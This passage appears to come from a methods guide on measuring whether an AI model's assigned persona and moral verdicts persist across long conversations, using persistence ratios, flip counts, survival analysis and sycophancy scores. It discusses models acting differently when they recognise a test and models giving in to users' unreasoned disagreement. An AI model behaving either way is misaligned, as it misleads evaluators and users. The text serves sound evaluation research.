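A model that recognises an experiment may hold its position more firmly than it would with a real user, or play its persona more carefully. Tennant and colleagues considered whether this explained some of Claude Opus 4.6's resistance. The system prompt can at least avoid revealing the test. Tang and colleagues used one that didn't mention the evaluation or how to handle disagreement.

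At the end, the tester could use one more copy of the conversation to ask the model whether anything seemed unusual, then compare verdicts from runs in which the model mentions a test with verdicts from the other runs. This is only a rough check, because the question may itself suggest a test, and a model may not mention a suspicion that influenced its verdicts.

### Human comparison groups

Comparing models' answers with people's would show whether an effect is unique to models. People have written 17,290 responses to 56 of Wang and Koch's dilemmas, about 309 per dilemma. These can be compared with models' first verdicts, but they can't show how people's judgments change during a conversation.

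A human comparison would put people through the same scripted exchanges, with each person limited to one condition. One group would answer as themselves, another would play the strict administrator, and a third would be real hospital administrators. The people playing a role are the closest equivalent of a model with a persona, and they might also slip out of character after discussing 20 recipes. A few conditions would be enough, such as those where the middle of the conversation is left out, filled with neutral talk, or filled with bare disagreement. The human results wouldn't settle whether a change of verdict is justified, since people show order effects too.

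### What to register in advance

With 35 cells, two final cases and several copies of each conversation, some differences will look large by chance. The tester should therefore publish a plan before the main runs. It should list the main comparisons, the number of runs, the smallest change that counts as meaningful and the rules for excluding a conversation. It should also specify how to treat refusals and answers without a clear verdict, because a count of flips would miss them.

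Fraile Navarro's study is a good example of test design. He wrote down his predictions, sample sizes and scoring rules before each set of experiments and dated every later addition. He expected repeated status checks to displace the persona, but it held in all 46 tests with the persona instruction in place, and he reported that his prediction was wrong. He also used the same dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 throughout, so model updates couldn't cause differences between experiments.

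The plan should state what each explanation predicts:

- If the persona instruction loses influence, its effect will shrink during neutral talk, whichever history the model receives.
- If earlier replies sustain the persona, the administrator's history will make the default assistant stricter.
- If the model is sycophantic, its rating will follow the user's bare opinion in both directions, and by more than it changes after a second look.
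- If a value case primes the model, it will change the rating of the student's case even when nobody has challenged anything.

More than one of these predictions could come true in the same model.

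## Measuring persistence, with a worked example

The simplest summary of how well a persona lasts is the persistence ratio, the share of the first-turn persona effect that remains at a later turn:

R(t) = E(t) / E(1)

If the first verdict counts as turn 0, the denominator is E(0). (This R is unrelated to the R for moral robustness.) R is 1 when the whole effect remains and 0 when none of it does. It is negative when the persona's verdicts have moved past the default assistant's.

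Suppose researchers test the strict hospital administrator and get these invented average ratings, on the scale from 1 to 7:

| When the model gives its rating | With the persona | Without it | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| After neutral talk | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| After an equally long conversation with a challenge | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Two thirds of the effect remains after neutral talk. The administrator's rating fell by 0.3 and the default assistant's rose by 0.1, so a quarter of the 0.4-point loss comes from the change in the default. Researchers who reused the default's first rating of 4.2 would get an R of 0.75 instead.

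The challenge reduced the persona effect by 0.2 more than the length of the conversation explains. It lowered the administrator's rating by 0.7 but also the default's by 0.5, so most of the administrator's drop was unrelated to the persona.

Even the remaining 0.2 may not mean that the challenge weakened the persona. Suppose the user's arguments move every verdict a quarter of the way towards 2.3. The administrator's verdict then drops from 5.1 to 4.4 and the default's from 4.3 to 3.8, as in the table. The student's case can help test this explanation, because the user never argued about it. If the persona effect on that case is the same after neutral talk and after the challenge, the challenge probably moved the verdict on the nurse without weakening the persona.

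### When the ratio misleads

The ratio R is unreliable when the first effect is small. If an effect of 0.2 falls to 0.1, R is 0.5. But if the first measurement is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, R could be anything from 0.33 to 1. When an effect of 1.2 falls to 0.6, the same error keeps R between 0.46 and 0.55. Researchers should therefore set a minimum first-turn effect in advance and report both effects along with the ratio.

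For the same reason, they should divide the average effects instead of averaging the ratios. Suppose the effect falls from 2.2 to 1.1 on one dilemma and rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2.5, and their average of 1.5 suggests that the persona's effect grew. But the average effect fell from 1.2 to 0.8, so R is 0.67.

Verdicts at the end of the scale cause a different problem. Suppose the administrator starts at 7 and the default assistant at 5, and the conversation makes the model one point stricter in general. The default rises to 6, but the administrator can't go above 7. R falls to 0.5 although the persona is as strong as before.

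Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in their study of sycophancy, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* Qwen3-4B never gave in to an objection in two versions of a multiple-choice test, so the rate could not go any lower. To check whether this limited range explained the model's unusual results, they also tested it with free-form answers, where it gave in 35.6% of the time.

An average can also hide opposite changes. If the persona effect grows from 1.2 to 2.0 on half of the dilemmas and reverses from 1.2 to −0.4 on the other half, the average is again 0.8 and R is again 0.67. A plot with one point per dilemma would show both changes.

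### Separating the instruction from the history

The effect of 0.8 after neutral talk could come from the persona instruction, from the replies the model wrote as the administrator, or from both. Suppose the researchers exchange the histories and get these ratings:

| Instruction at the final question | Default assistant's history | Administrator's history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Strict administrator | 4.9 | 5.1 |

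With the default's history, the instruction raises the rating by 0.6. Without the instruction, the administrator's history raises it by 0.5. If the two influences simply added up, the model would reach 5.4 with both, but it only reaches 5.1. The difference is the interaction:

5.1 − 4.9 − 4.8 + 4.3 = −0.3

So the effects of the instruction and the history partly overlap. The instruction adds only 0.3 when the administrator's history is present, and the history adds only 0.2 when the instruction is present. A researcher who only deleted the instruction from the persona's conversation would see a small drop and might conclude that the instruction hardly mattered any more, even though it can still produce an effect of 0.6 by itself.

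At the first turn there was no history, so the instruction produced the whole effect of 1.2. With the default's history, the instruction's effect is now half of that, while R is 0.67. The persona's own replies therefore make its effect look more persistent than the instruction's effect is. Distance alone may not fully explain why the instruction lost half its strength, because 20 replies in the default's voice may also work against it.

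The interaction needs more data than the other comparisons. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.1, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2, so a value of −0.3 could easily be due to chance.

### The noise floor

Some verdicts change when researchers run the same test again. If 18 of 100 verdicts change sides after a challenge and 7 of 100 change on a rerun, the challenge has raised the flip rate by only 11 percentage points.

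The share of verdicts that the challenge really changed may differ a little from 11%, because a random change can cancel a real one. If the challenge changes a share c of the verdicts, and random variation then reverses 7% of all verdicts, the observed flip rate is

0.93 × c + 0.07 × (1 − c) = 0.18

which gives a c of about 13%. This assumes that noise affects all cases equally, which it doesn't.

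In the 2,939 forum quarrels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, models' verdicts were noisiest and most fragile in borderline cases. Edits to the text changed 54.0% of the original verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other people.

They also ran 200 of the posts 15 times each and measured the spread of the verdicts with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all runs agree. At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted flip rate after an edit was between 15 and 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was between 35 and 55%. To avoid counting the same random answer twice, they calculated entropy from 14 runs and used the remaining run as the reference for flips.

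A persona can therefore change the noise floor. If it moves a case from a clear 6 to a borderline 4, the verdict will flip more often even when nobody challenges it. Researchers need to rerun each dilemma both with and without the persona.

The reruns also have to be compared in the same way as the edited posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise rates count every post on which three runs didn't all agree. For DeepSeek V3 that was 13.4% of posts, but two runs would differ on only about 9%, because when three runs split two to one, only two of the three pairs disagree. The flip rates compare each edited post with the majority verdict of three runs, which is more stable than a single run. A matching noise floor, averaged over the four models, would be roughly 3 to 6% instead of the published 8.3%. Small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, so they may have had a slight effect.

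Turning off randomness can hide how often a model gives in to a user. If the model does so in 20% of runs with randomness on, its most likely answer is still to hold its position, so a test that records only that answer will measure a rate of 0%. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran every question 20 times in each condition.

### Counting flips over several turns

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced two measures for repeated challenges. If y_t is the model's position at turn t, then

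turn of flip = average over conversations of the first t at which y_t differs from the expected position

number of flips = average over conversations of how often y_t differs from y_{t−1}

Suppose one model's verdicts over five turns are report, report, quiet, quiet, quiet, and another's are report, report, quiet, report, quiet. Both first flip at turn 3, but the first model flips only once, while the second flips three times.

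SYCON Bench, by Hong and colleagues, tests 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debates, the model had to defend an assigned side while the user repeated the same disagreement four times without giving a reason. The "turn of flip" score seems to count the turns a model held its position, up to five, since an average can be below 1. Qwen2.5-72B had a turn of flip of 4.90 and 0.02 flips per debate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.47 and 0.25, and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.83 and 2.63. When Qwen2.5-7B was told to reason as a person called Andrew, its turn of flip rose to 4.02. A persona can therefore make a small model much firmer, at least when it defends an assigned side.

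In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that SYCON Bench doesn't distinguish giving in to pressure from changing an answer for a good reason. This objection matters more for the benchmark's questions about stereotypes, where the user cites a news article, study or statistic at turn 4, than for the debates, where the user disagrees without giving a reason. In *FIGS*, a judge model applies separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence, so a model that ignores a good reason also fails.

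Flip counts have other weaknesses in a study of personas. A persona effect can disappear without any flips, for example if the administrator drops from 6 to the default assistant's 5. A persona can also flip later only because it started further from the midpoint. If the administrator starts at 6 and the default at 5, and both fall by half a point per turn, the default reaches the midpoint of 4 after two turns and the administrator after four. Flips also happen by chance. If two runs disagree 7% of the time, 20 ratings from separate copies of a conversation will contain about 1.3 flips on average, even if nothing influences the model.

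Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, give early answers more weight. Their test starts with a factual question that the model answers correctly, followed by eight challenges such as "Are you sure?". With s_i equal to 1 if the answer is correct in round i and 0 if it isn't, the score is

s_0 + s_1γ + s_2γ² + … , with γ between 0 and 1/2

For moral verdicts, s_i could be 1 if the model is still on its original side. Because γ is below 1/2, each round counts for more than all later rounds together. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right only in the first of four rounds scores 1, and a model that is wrong in the first and right in the other three scores 0.62. This weighting makes sense if an early mistake does the most harm, but it is a poor measure of whether a persona lasts, because round 10 has a weight of only 0.0001.

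### Conversations that never flip

Calculating an average turn of flip requires assigning a number to conversations in which the model never flips. *Firm or Fickle?* gives two conflicting rules. Its formula assigns these conversations the number of rounds plus one, which is 9, while its text assigns them −1. If the model flips in round 1 in half of the conversations and never flips in the other half, the average is 5 under the formula and 0 under the text. The rule in the text would also give the lowest score to a model that never flips.

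Time-to-flip analysis, which statisticians call survival analysis, avoids made-up numbers. At each turn, researchers calculate the hazard, the share of the conversations still without a flip that flip at that turn:

h(t) = flips at turn t / conversations without a flip before turn t

The share that survives to turn t is then [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

Suppose 8 of 40 conversations flip at the first challenge and 4 of the remaining 32 flip at the second. Three more then end because the model refuses to continue, and 5 of the remaining 25 flip at the third challenge. The hazards are 0.2, 0.125 and 0.2, so the estimated survival after three challenges is 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.8 = 56%. The three conversations that ended in refusal count only in the first two hazards. The method assumes that they would otherwise have flipped at the same rate as the others, which may be wrong if models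 tend to refuse when they are close to flipping.

### Comparing opposite nudges

A model may flip because of the user's opinion or for some other reason. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, isolate the user's opinion by asking the same question with opposite hints. For quarrels from Reddit, the user adds that the author of the post is at fault or that the author is not at fault, in otherwise matching words. The score is

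S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

P₊ is the share of answers that blame the author after the hint that the author is at fault, P₋ is the share after the opposite hint, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the shares are 60% and 30%, S is 0.30. An S of 0 means the hints made no difference.

Mistral Large 3 had an average score of 0.52 on 500 quarrels, which corresponds to blaming the author about 3.3 times as often after one hint as after the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. Each model could write only one token, so these figures may not apply to models that reason before answering.

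The score can be calculated without a judge model or a correct answer, but it can exaggerate an effect. Shares of 4% and 2% also give 0.30, although few verdicts changed. When one share is zero, the score depends mostly on τ. In a test where models picked the better of two responses, Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 for one wording, close to the maximum of 6 that τ = 0.000001 allows. With τ = 0.01, the same answers would score about 2. Researchers should report both shares alongside the score.

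A model that ignores everything the user writes also scores 0, so a study needs a separate test of whether the model responds to relevant facts. Researchers could compare S with and without the persona, both at the first turn and in copies of the conversation made at turn 30, to find out whether the persona makes the model more or less sycophantic over time.

Comparing opposite hints is informative only if the hints differ in no other way. Gupta and colleagues found a second difference in SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before and after a model answers. At the two weakest objection strengths, only the objections made before the answer named a specific answer. When they added objections that came after the answer and also named one, they found that naming by itself raised agreement with the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. In three of five tests that held naming constant,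 the effect of timing was the opposite of SycEval's result.

The position of the formatting instruction also mattered. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8. The request for a rating should therefore have the same wording and position at every turn.

### Testing whether a difference is real

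McNemar's test compares two yes-or-no results for the same cases. Suppose researchers run each of 100 dilemmas once with a challenge and once with a second look. The verdict flips on 18 dilemmas after the challenge and on 7 after the second look. Three dilemmas flip both times, which leaves 15 that flip only after the challenge and 4 that flip only after the second look. If both messages had the same effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The other 81 dilemmas don't affect the result.

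Rabby and colleagues used the test for a different question, whether disagreement made models stricter or more lenient. In InternVL3.5-38B, 96.4% of the flips on real-world images went from "not morally wrong" to "morally wrong". GPT-4o's flips on synthetic images showed no reliable direction. The user always disputed the first verdict, so every flip moved towards the user's position, and this use of the test can't show whether the model was giving in. They also corrected for the number of models because, with many tests, some will look significant by chance.

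McNemar's test needs one pair of results per dilemma. With several runs and a seven-point scale, a mixed-effects model is more suitable. For the worked example, it would be

rating = 4.2 + 1.2P + 0.1L − 0.4PL − 0.5C − 0.2PC + d + e

P is 1 with the persona, L is 1 after a long conversation, and C is 1 if that conversation contained a challenge; each is otherwise 0. The term d allows some dilemmas to get higher ratings than others, and e is the remaining variation. The two numbers that matter most are −0.4, the change in the persona effect after neutral talk, and −0.2, the further change from the challenge.

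The statistical model should also let the persona effect differ between dilemmas. If the effect varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, 40 dilemmas leave a standard error of at least 0.16, however often researchers run each one. Treating ten runs of each dilemma as 400 independent results would give a standard error of 0.05 and make the conclusion look far more certain than it is. Since the steps on a rating scale may not be equal, researchers should check the result with a regression for ordered ratings, like the one Tennant and colleagues used.

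To show that a persona didn't fade, researchers can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the change is reliably smaller than a limit they set in advance, such as 0.2 points. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a very small study could produce one even if the persona had faded. Gupta and colleagues used an equivalence test to confirm that moving the format instruction had no meaningful effect on Qwen3-4B's free-form answers.

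### Checking a model judge

If a second model turns free text into verdicts, people should label a sample of the same replies without knowing the judge's answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In SYCON Bench, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 98.4% of debate replies, with a κ of 0.917. These figures imply chance agreement of about 81%, which is high because DeepSeek-V3, the only model in this check, nearly always kept its side. κ was 0.690 on the questions about stereotypes, where replies were less direct, and 0.631 on those with false assumptions.

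Agreement can be much worse for moral verdicts. With five categories, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, matched one human rater on 47.5% of replies and the other on 55.9%. It classified 40% of replies as giving no verdict, compared with 15 to 19% for the humans. With two categories, κ rose to between 0.79 and 0.90.

A judge's error cancels out of E(t) if it is the same in every condition, but not if it depends on the persona's style. Suppose the true persona effect stays at 1.2, but the judge rates the administrator's replies 0.3 points too strict because they sound stern. The measured effect starts at 1.5. If the stern tone then fades, the measured effect falls to 1.2, and R is 0.8 even though the verdicts haven't changed. The sample for human raters should therefore include early and late replies, with and without the persona, and the raters shouldn't know which is which.

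### Choosing a measure

A study of persistence should use E(t) as its main measure, because flips and sycophancy scores can change while the persona effect stays the same. The other measures are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | Measure | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the persona effect remains? | E(t), with R(t) as a summary | Mixed-effects model |
| Does the instruction or the history maintain it? | Ratings with exchanged histories | Mixed-effects model with an interaction |
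| Did confidence in a rating change before the rating did? | Probabilities behind the ratings, as in Wang and Koch's study | Paired comparison for each dilemma |
| Does a challenge flip more verdicts than a second look? | Flip rates after each | McNemar's test for single runs, mixed-effects model for repeated runs |
| Does the verdict follow the user's opinion? | *SWAY* score, with both shares | Paired comparison for each dilemma |
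| When does the model first give way? | Turn of flip | Time-to-flip analysis |
| Does it keep changing sides? | Number of flips | Comparison with flips between reruns |
| Does it hold its position in the first few rounds? | Score from *Firm or Fickle?* | Paired comparison for each dilemma |
| Was the change justified? | Separate rules for pressure and evidence, as in *FIGS* | Human check of the judge |
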